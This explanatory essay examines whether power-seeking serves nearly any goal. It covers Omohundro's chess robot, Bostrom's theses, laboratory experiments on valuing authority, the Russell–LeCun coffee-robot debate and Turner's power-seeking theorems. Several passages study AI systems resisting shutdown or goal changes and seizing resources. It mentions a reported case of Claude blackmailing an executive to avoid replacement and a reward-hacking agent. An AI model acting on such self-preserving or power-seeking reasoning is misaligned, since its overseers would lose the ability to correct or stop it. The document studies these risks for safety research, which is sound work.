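# Is Power Useful for Any Goal, or Only for Agents with Human-like Motives?

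## Why does anyone ask what power is for?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour that helps an AI system gain or keep the means to shape what happens, such as money, computers, access to other systems and influence over people. Since the late 2000s, some researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek power by default, whatever it was designed to do, because power helps with almost any goal. Much of the case that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity rests on that argument. Critics reply that the desire for power is peculiar to humans and other evolved creatures, and that a machine need not share it.

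The dispute depends on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or perhaps a program. A final goal, or terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Suppose a woman saves up for a train ticket because she wants to see her brother. Seeing him is her final goal, while saving money and buying the ticket are instrumental goals. If he turns up at her door, she loses interest in the ticket. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the general point that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

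### Power to do what?

Power in the broadest sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A person with savings, good health and a pilot's licence has more of it than the same person without them. The most obvious way to get more power is to acquire generic resources, which have many uses, such as money, energy, computing power and information.

Power over others is narrower. It is the ability to make other agents do things, or to stop them from doing things. A prison guard has this power over dozens of people but may have little say in how anything else turns out, and a hermit with a good workshop can do a great deal without it. Arguments about AI tend to start from the broad sense of power and finish with the narrow one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which sets out the argument premise by premise, begins with the hypothesis that strategic,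 intelligent agents will have instrumental incentives to gain "various types of power" and ends with systems that disempower humanity. The step from the broad sense to the narrow one needs its own support, since an agent can often increase what it is able to do without gaining power over anyone.

Power in the broad sense is an ability to do something, so the prediction that a machine will want power sounds incomplete until someone adds what the power is for. One reply is that the purpose hardly matters. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites Carlsmith's loose definition of power as whatever helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective. Carlsmith grants that power in this sense is useful for many goals "almost by definition". But someone still has to show which concrete things fit the definition in a given environment, and whether they help with the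 particular agent's goal.

People often seem to want power as an end in itself. A politician may cling to office after dropping every policy he entered it for. He may want something else, such as status, or office may have become a final goal for him. Such people are familiar enough to affect how we hear the word "power". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) concedes that talk of power-seeking evokes "power-hungry" people who pursue it for its own sake. This association leads to the suspicion that anyone who predicts a power-hungry machine has projected a human trait onto it.

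### Two answers

One answer to the suspicion is that power helps with nearly any goal, so an agent can seek it without wanting it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of someone who wants only to stay alive, might be attacked, and cannot count on others to retaliate. That person often has good reason to seek power without any lust for it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing in Scientific American, made the same argument about a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Nobody gave the robot a desire to survive, but it has an incentive to disable its own off switch because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off.

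A footnote to *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* helps distinguish an instrumental wish to survive from a human-like one. If self-sacrifice were the best way to deliver the coffee, a robot without a survival instinct might sacrifice itself more readily than a person would.

The opposing answer is that an agent wants power only if it has human-like motives, such as the drives for status, dominance, approval or pleasure that evolution gave people. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has defended a version of this view against Russell. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) is a recent statement of it. Living things must keep feeding and repairing themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives to do so. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts.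 Heylighen concludes that they lack the motivation for self-preservation, dominance or competition over resources that the frightening scenarios require.

Most of this doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which also gets its goal from somebody else and which Russell never supposed was afraid. To answer Russell, a critic has to deny that a goal supplied by someone else gives a system reason to acquire means. Heylighen argues for this separately, claiming that actions in the real world have too many possible outcomes for any physical computer to evaluate a realistic set of preferences over them, and that this rules out the reasoning that is supposed to lead so many agents to the same subgoals. But this objection has little to do with evolution, and it may prove too much, since people can't evaluate every outcome either and still recognize that money is useful.

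People in the AI industry also disagree about whether power serves nearly any goal. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described the pessimists' case as a "vague conceptual argument" with many hidden assumptions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, answered that power is useful for any goal "it does not directly contradict".

### Omohundro's chess robot

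The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the original version of the instrumental argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which he presented at a conference in March 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he uses the example of a chess-playing robot.

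To follow it one needs two terms from decision theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number that records how much an agent wants it. For the robot, the number might be how many games it wins. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Omohundro's robot picks the action with the highest total.

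Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its owners will unplug it before it plays any of them. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000, or 900 wins. If it can make the plug completely safe by giving up time worth 20 wins, it can expect 980. So it guards the plug, and the calculation doesn't involve fear. If guarding the plug took time worth more than 100 wins, the robot would leave it alone.

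Omohundro (2013) observed in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a utility function counting only chess gives no negative weight to murder, so nothing in it would stop a robot from killing an owner who tried to unplug it. The robot also needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

The 2007 paper goes through the drives in this order:

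- to model their own operation and improve themselves;
- to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions;
- to approximate rational economic behaviour;
- to protect the utility function from modification, and the system that measures utility from corruption;
- to protect themselves from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro argued that an AI system that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to loss. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. He thought a system able to rewrite itself would notice such weaknesses and remove them if the repair took few enough resources. Others are less convinced. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), assumes that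 agents maximise expected utility but doubts the argument that optimisation must make them do so.

Omohundro's robot comes with a ready-made utility function, but engineers make most current AI systems by training them. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation, which engineers use to train or score a learning system. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward, sometimes with unintended results. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose reward depended on keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what the trained system wants, if it wants anything, and a theorem about reward functions does not automatically apply to final goals.

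### Bostrom's two theses

Omohundro chose the word "drives" and compared his robot to a paranoid human sociopath, which did little to ease the suspicion that he was projecting human motives onto machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objected that "drive" suggests an urge that willpower can resist. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to file one.

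Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, and perhaps its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom accepts much of what the critics say about human motives, but argues that dangerous behaviour can arise without them.

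Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with objective moral truths, because an agent could be very good at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp such truths or respond to them.

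The prediction of power-seeking depends on the orthogonality thesis. If enough intelligence always brought benevolence or a distaste for control, a very capable agent might see what power could do for it and still decline it because of its final goals. The thesis denies that intelligence guarantees such motives, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. As Tarsney points out, the argument for danger therefore also needs the premise that giving an artificial agent the right values is hard, or at least that it is hard to be confident of success before releasing the agent. Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. He could be right about language models even if Bostrom is right about possible agents in general.

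Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to make unfamiliar agents somewhat predictable, even if final goals can vary so freely. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom names five such goals and qualifies each one.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with many final goals | When the reason weakens or fails |
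|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Exact copies can carry on the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will keep pursuing them | Partners will deal only with an agent that takes on keeping its promises as a final goal |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | Reliable expert advice is available, or learning costs more than it returns |
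| Technological perfection | Better technology gets more out of the same inputs | The agent has no use for the technology, or development costs too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold everything within reach, or the agent lacks the technology to exploit more |

The question of human motives comes up most directly with resource acquisition. Bostrom observes that people gather far more than their biological needs require, and that much of this comes from wanting status, mates, friends and influence. He argues that a superintelligence with no social rivals would not necessarily stop at a modest level, such as enough computers to run its own mind. Given mature technology, it could turn extra matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or stronger defences, and such projects could use up more than a planet's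 worth of resources. How far this applies to a particular agent depends on whether more resources would help it achieve its goal.

Tarsney notes that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom explicitly used the word "power" much. Later writers adopted it as a general term for staying alive, acquiring resources and thinking better, since all of these maintain or increase an agent's ability to get what it wants. Some have since tried to prove mathematically that most possible goals favour having more options. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's wording moves from claiming that certain things would help with many goals to claiming that many agents will pursue them. An agent usually has several goals, and one may rule out what would help with another.

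## Is the wish for power an evolved human trait that machines lack?

People are the power-seekers we know best, and evolution probably helped make them want power. How much we can infer from them about machines depends on why they want it. If they want power mainly for its own sake, because natural selection gave them a taste for it, a machine without that taste lacks the main cause of power-seeking in people. But if people seek power mainly because it helps them get other things, a machine with a goal might have the same reason to want it.

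### From means to end

Thomas Hobbes thought people seek power for largely practical reasons. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined a man's power as his present means to get some future good, and he attributed to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. He explained that a man may be content with moderate power and still need more, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

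Hobbes allowed that some people simply enjoy conquest. Their neighbours, who would otherwise have been happy to stay within modest bounds, must then expand for their own safety. Having something to lose and good reason not to trust the people around them is enough to make them do this, even if they have no instinct for domination.

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill explained how people come to desire a means for its own sake. He was defending the claim that people desire nothing but happiness, so he had to explain why they seem to desire other things for themselves. His clearest case was money, which is worth only what it will buy, yet many people would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought they first want money for what it brings, come to associate the two, and end up counting the possession of money as part of their happiness. He said the same of power and fame,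 except that these also give some immediate pleasure. Even so, he thought the strongest natural attraction of power was the help it gives with our other wishes. The politician who clings to office after dropping his policies could have come to value power in this way.

Mill's process requires a learner that comes to value whatever has regularly led to things it already values. Such a learner does not obviously need an evolved brain, which is one reason to ask whether training could give a machine human-like motives.

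According to the evolutionary account, natural selection has made many social animals want rank for its own sake. High rank brings more food and more mates, so animals that strive for it leave more offspring, whether or not they know what rank is for. Humans can also gain standing without threatening anyone, by being good at something that others want to learn. Researchers call this prestige and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or intimidation.

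Critics of the instrumental argument rely on this evolutionary account, but the account itself depends on power being useful. Selection favoured the desire for power because power helped animals survive and reproduce. A machine has no need to reproduce, so the disagreement is over whether power would be useful for the machine's own goals.

### What people pay to keep control

In ordinary life it's hard to tell whether someone wants power or its benefits, because high office usually comes with a salary and more say over one's own work. Economists have tried to separate the two with experiments in which power costs money. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) paired "principals" with "agents", most of them students in Zurich, for ten rounds of a card game.

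Each pair saw 36 cards, 35 of them face down. One hidden card paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40 points, and each of these paid the other player somewhat less. The other hidden cards paid nothing, and the face-up card paid each player 10 points. Both players could first pay to search. A search effort of $E$ per cent gave a player an $E$ per cent chance of learning where all the cards were, and cost $25(E/100)^2$ points. The player without authority could then recommend a card, and the player with authority picked one.

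The principal began with authority and could hand it to the agent before the search. In two versions of the game, delegating was the profitable choice. The agent's favourite card was worth 35 points to the principal, nearly as much as her own favourite, and an agent with authority had more reason to search. A principal who cared only about points would have delegated every time, but principals delegated in only 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other. In the second of these, those who delegated earned about 45% more than those who kept authority.

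Pessimism about the agents doesn't explain why principals kept authority. Fehr and colleagues asked the principals how hard they expected the agent to search, then used the answers to calculate what each principal could expect to earn. In the version with the higher delegation rate, 92% of the decisions to keep authority had lower expected earnings than delegating, given the principal's own beliefs. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round session with a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5% of the time in the second half.

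Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some delegated, found the cards themselves, and then saw the agent pick a different card from the one they wanted. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals whose search had failed, although both groups earned the same from the agent's card. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep authority partly to avoid regretting that they gave it up.

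In the other two versions, the agent's favourite card earned the principal only 20 points, so keeping authority was profitable. Principals gave it up in 13.9% and 16.3% of rounds, and money alone is enough to explain most of their decisions to keep it. A machine that only maximized points would have kept authority more reliably than people did in these versions and given it away in the others. So in this game, removing the human motive reduces power-seeking only when keeping authority is unprofitable.

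Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to measure how much people value the right to decide. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan, and they give an example of the method in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. A principal can run a risky project herself or let an agent run it. She chooses an effort that would give her own project a 50% chance of success. She also states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him run the project, say one that gives a 40% chance. At that threshold she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

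Later the experimenters offer her the same two prospects as lotteries, without telling her where the numbers come from. Keeping control becomes a 50% chance of 195 points and otherwise 75. Delegating becomes a 40% chance of 190 points and otherwise 100. Both lotteries also pay another participant, as the project did, so that her feelings about other people's earnings affect both stages alike. For each lottery she names the smallest certain sum she would take instead, known as its certainty equivalent. Suppose she names 140 for the control lottery and 160 for the delegation lottery. As a lottery, delegation is worth 20 points more to her, yet in the game she treated the two as equal. The right to decide must have made up the difference:

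$$IV = ce(DL) - ce(CL) = 160 - 140 = 20$$

Here $IV$ is the intrinsic value of the decision right, and $ce(DL)$ and $ce(CL)$ are the certainty equivalents of the delegation and control lotteries. Ferreira and colleagues report that the right to decide was worth 27 points in the original Swiss data.

They also wanted to know what people were paying for. In one version of their experiment the agent was a person. In another a computer program took the agent's place, so the principal had nobody to rule and nobody to be ruled by. In a third version the program made decisions on behalf of a person who sat by passively and received the agent's earnings. Differences between the versions give a value for each motive, in points:

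| Motive | How the experiment isolates it | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance (carrying out one's own decision) | Value of control when the only alternative is a program | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power (affecting or deciding for someone else) | Extra value when the program acts for a passive person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence (not being subject to another person's decision) | Extra value when a person, rather than a program, would decide | −1.1 | −12.1 |

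Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. The sums are small, since 100 points were worth €2.50 in France. But the pattern is hard to explain by a desire for dominance, because these principals paid to avoid giving control to a program that chose its effort at random. Ferreira and colleagues warn against concluding that people don't care about power, because their laboratory had removed the status and recognition that usually come with it.

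### Control over other people

Other experiments do find that some people value deciding what happens to someone else. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) charged participants a fixed fee for the power to set another player's earnings anywhere from $0 to $16.30. Some people bought this power even though they gained no money from it. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let buyers choose how much power to buy. Two players each started with $12.30, and one could spend up to $2 to widen the range within which she could raise or lower the other's earnings. In a parallel game, she could change only the other player's "points", which were worth nothing.

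Many participants bought as much power over worthless points as over real money, and many bought a wider range than they went on to use. It made no difference whether the buyer knew for certain that her choice would count, or whether the other player would learn about it. Gidseg concludes that these participants enjoyed having the options. The largest group, 37% of the sample, sometimes raised the other player's earnings and sometimes lowered them. Another 28% bought power but never used it to lower anyone's earnings, 10% bought it but never used it to raise them, and 24% bought power at most once.

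So some people will pay for power over others even when it has no use. But they paid at most $2, in a laboratory where the alternative was to do nothing, so I don't think this shows much ambition. Curiosity or boredom could partly explain why they paid.

In *Power and Choice*, M. Ena Inesi of London Business School and her colleagues proposed that people want both power and choice because they need personal control, so one can substitute for the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It’s All About Control*, their experiments supported this, showing that people who lack power want more choice and people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

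Nine studies in Europe, the United States and India distinguished between experiencing power as influence over others and experiencing it as freedom from their influence. People who saw it as freedom wanted power more, while seeing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy also reduced the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. However, people who seek power to gain autonomy may not get it. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, pooled data from several hundred people and found that having more influence over others was not associated with having more autonomy.

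If these psychologists are right, much of the human desire for power is a desire not to have other people interfere, which is closer to the motive of Hobbes's worried neighbours than to that of his conquerors. The evidence has gaps. People may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they like bossing others about. The participants had also spent many years learning that control is useful, so the experiments can't show whether the taste for it comes from natural selection or the kind of learning Mill described. And to isolate that taste, the economists had to remove the practical benefits of power, which are the only benefits that matter to the instrumental argument.

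### The coffee argument

On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws. It helped individuals among our primate ancestors gain rank, so we assume intelligence and the drive to dominate go together.

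Not all intelligent animals seek dominance. Female orangutans don't, and female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, though male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun took this as a sign that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

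The animal examples are good evidence that intelligence and dominance can occur separately. They are weaker evidence that dominance has no use beyond satisfying a drive, since the male elephants fight over something they couldn't otherwise get.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed in the comments. Elliot Olds, a commenter, complained that LeCun had never addressed the instrumental argument. Olds wrote that an AI system with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it would interfere with making money.

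Russell then expressed the point as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it from one situation to another and collects rewards on the way. In his example, the robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that his robot had no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

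A little algebra shows what the example depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it gets the coffee, and let $r$ be the chance that pressing the button backfires and ruins the errand. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability $1-r$ if it presses and $1-p$ if it doesn't. It does better by pressing whenever

$$r < p$$

In Russell's example, $r$ is zero, so any positive $p$ is enough. The same reasoning applies to Omohundro's chess robot, which guards its plug.

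Zador's objection was, in effect, that $r$ is large. Humans would retaliate, and they might build protector robots solely to stop other robots from killing people. A robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could also choose from endless gentler ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

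Russell replied that switching off the human was the best solution in the problem as he had defined it. He added that he also wants to avoid a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off. I think Russell has the stronger argument. Zador gives good reasons to doubt that a coffee robot would kill, but a robot that uses a forcefield to keep people from the switch still has power over them.

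### LeCun's safeguards

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to answer Russell. LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. He added that competent engineers would build safeguards into the objective of any very powerful machine and keep a way to add new terms if it behaved badly. If all this failed, he said, people could still physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to neutralise it. He argued that the second machine would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

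Only the remark about the delivered coffee addresses whether the robot has a reason to protect itself, and it implies that the robot has one until the coffee arrives. A task that ends does shorten the time the robot has that reason. But someone who tries to switch the robot off will likely do so because they dislike what it is doing while it fetches the coffee, when it still has a reason to protect itself.

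A robot that cares only about coffee has reason to resist if engineers later try to add new terms to its objective. Bostrom calls this motive to protect one's current goals "goal-content integrity". Engineers would have to put the update mechanism beyond the robot's reach or give the robot an objective under which it accepts corrections.

LeCun thought the scenario needed people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi likewise asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it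 is safe enough.

Russell said that people build such machines all the time, and mentioned social media systems designed to maximise clicks. LeCun responded that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The case gives some support to both men, since the company chose a bad objective and later changed it. But it isn't much like the coffee robot, because neither of them suggested that the software had done anything to prevent the change.

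LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then did its task without reference to that objective. This was a fair description in 2019, but it is no longer very reassuring because companies now sell AI agents that choose their own steps towards a goal.

Bengio did the most to mediate between the two sides. He thought the dispute came down to whether people can deal with the gap between the objective they give a machine and what they really want, and he wasn't sure they can. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not, given what was at stake.

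Bengio also worried that a single foolish or greedy person might release a dangerous system, however good the safeguards. He feared too that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting flaws in the rules, and each flaw does more damage and leaves less time to react. He suggested that no person, company or AI system should have too much power, which would be sensible whatever makes agents seek it.

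Near the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk that someone would accidentally build a system that had a bad objective, was powerful enough to threaten humanity, and somehow could not be modified.

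### A drive or a reason

Zador and LeCun's article was about whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate, while Russell was asking what an agent with a particular task has reason to do. He never claimed that intelligence brings such a drive, and his coffee argument works just as well if Zador and LeCun are right about primates, elephants and testosterone.

Their article makes it plausible that intelligence alone doesn't produce a will to dominate, which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also implies. It gives much weaker support to the claim that machines won't protect themselves or seek power. Evolution can produce a survival instinct, but self-protective behaviour could have other sources.

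The coffee argument proves that an objective that doesn't include survival can still make it optimal to disable an off switch. One example can't show how many objectives have this effect, or whether a real robot would discover the strategy and act on it. Russell went further in a Vanity Fair interview, which LeCun quoted in the thread, saying that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its existence. This is too strong, since a robot whose only goal is to be switched off has no such reason.

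If the danger came only from a built-in drive for power, engineers could avoid it by not building one in. But a reason to seek power that follows from the task will be there unless engineers do something to remove or outweigh it. LeCun seems to accept this in his comparison with brakes, since a car has brakes only if someone fits them. His real disagreement with Russell was over how hard the brakes are to design.

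At one point LeCun connected the two issues. He argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, because otherwise we couldn't explain why animals that aren't social, such as orangutans, don't try to dominate others. But an orangutan that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others, in which case the instrumental account also predicts that it won't try. Instrumental goals can also drive behaviour strongly, since people spend much of their lives earning money and nobody thinks evolution gave us a specific drive to do that.

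### Later versions

LeCun still makes this argument about machines he expects to become smarter than people. In a later Twitter post, he compared them to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want to take the boss's place. The staff are a good example of intelligence without a drive to dominate, but they are less reassuring about whether an agent would seek power as a means to another goal. An adviser who cares a great deal about a policy will sometimes work around a boss who is blocking it, and human advisers also have careers, friends and consciences that restrain them.

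Russell's side has changed its argument less, although Mowshowitz's exception for goals that power would directly contradict is more careful than "any goal whatsoever".

Some defenders of the evolutionary objection accept that it may hold only while people control which AI systems are kept. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, cites Zador and LeCun for the optimists' view that AI systems won't be selfish because they aren't products of natural selection. Dan Hendrycks had argued that the race to develop AI already exposes these systems to natural selection. An essay published by Human Progress replies that the process is more like the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems to keep and favour obedient ones. Its author accepts that AI systems which copied themselves and competed outside human control could well evolve to resist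 being switched off.

The same essay also replies that the coffee argument misunderstands the goals of machines. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and only within one game. No chess program resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. That is true, but an ordinary chess program has no representation of its own plug and no move that would protect it. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that had both. The lack of resistance in ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence about how a system would behave if it knew where its off switch was and could stop someone from using it.

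The essay claims that today's language models are equally indifferent to shutdown. In one experiment, Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, which the essay explains as a kind of role-play. It concedes that this explanation is only partly comforting, since a system that imitates scheming people can do harm without having their motives.

The essay recommends that future systems pursue their tasks only while they are running and always remain subject to further instructions. The first condition doesn't achieve much alone, because a robot that earns a reward for every cup of coffee it delivers while running will earn more if it runs longer. The second condition is more effective, provided that the robot puts obeying instructions ahead of delivering coffee.

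The essay also suggests a rule that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. In Russell's example, the robot would then leave the button alone, because pressing it would earn nothing, while not pressing it would still give a $1-p$ chance of the reward. LeCun was right that a suitable term in the objective can change the robot's choice.

The designers still have to define resistance. Disabling the human clearly counts, and so does Zador's forcefield. It is less clear whether a robot is resisting if it fetches the coffee while its owner is asleep, or if it talks her out of using the switch.

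## Do most possible goals favour having more options?

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set out to find how many goals give a machine the reason Russell's coffee robot has to protect itself. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They were responding partly to Zador and LeCun's article, and traced the tendency to the structure of the environment without assuming human-like instincts.

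### A world without a goal

Turner and colleagues used the same kind of model as Russell, a Markov decision process, but did not specify the agent's goal. Their model has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. An action may determine the next state or only the probabilities of several possible next states. The agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there. Because the reward function is unspecified, one can ask what an ideal agent would do under each possible reward function.

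A discount rate, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so when $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient.

Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't come back. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either the lower or the upper state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but it has to go back down after one step in the upper state.

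### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, an agent's ability to achieve one goal is the total discounted reward it would collect by acting perfectly, so they measure its power by averaging over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

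Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ with reward function $R$, and $\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}$ is the average over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

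Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2. From the lower state on the right, the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

The left-hand room takes a little more work. Let $a$ be the reward in the lower state, where the agent starts, and $b$ the reward in the upper state. If $a$ is larger, the agent stays and earns $a$ at every step. If $b$ is larger, its best plan is to alternate, earning $b$, then $a$, then $b$ again, which comes to $(b+\gamma a)/(1+\gamma)$ per step after discounting. One expression covers both cases:

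$$\frac{\max(a,b)+\gamma a}{1+\gamma}$$

The larger of $a$ and $b$ averages 2/3, and $a$ averages 1/2, which gives the power in the middle row of this table.

| Starting state | What the agent can do | Power | Power at $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay there | $1/2$ | 0.50 |
| Lower state, left-hand room | Stay, or alternate between two states | $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.59 |
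| Lower state, right-hand room | Settle in the better of two states | $2/3$ | 0.67 |

Even with random goals, extra options soon add very little power. When an agent can choose among $n$ states, all one step away, its power is $n/(n+1)$. Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001.

These values also depend on the distribution of goals. If the agent gets a reward only when it is shut down, shutdown is the state with the most power. Tarsney, who defines power and instrumental convergence in a very similar way, warns that a result gives only limited support to Bostrom's thesis if it depends on substantial assumptions about final goals or the environment.

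### What counts as most

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many shuffles support the claim as oppose it.

They apply the same idea to whole distributions of reward functions. To compare two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$, such as the power of two states, they require that for every distribution $\mathcal D$

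$$\#\{\mathcal D': f_1(\mathcal D')>f_2(\mathcal D')\}\;\ge\;\#\{\mathcal D': f_1(\mathcal D')<f_2(\mathcal D')\}$$

where $\mathcal D'$ runs through all the shuffled versions of $\mathcal D$ and $\#$ means "the number of". A draw satisfies this condition. If only one of the eight states carries a reward, for example, three placements favour going left and three favour going right.

At least as many reward functions favour the right-hand room as the left. Swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms turns any reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right, because whatever the agent could do on the left, it can now do on the right for the same reward. Different reward functions have different counterparts under this swap, so none is counted twice. The right is also favoured by some reward functions that have no counterpart favouring the left. These put the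 highest reward in an upper state, where the agent can stay only if it is in the right-hand room.

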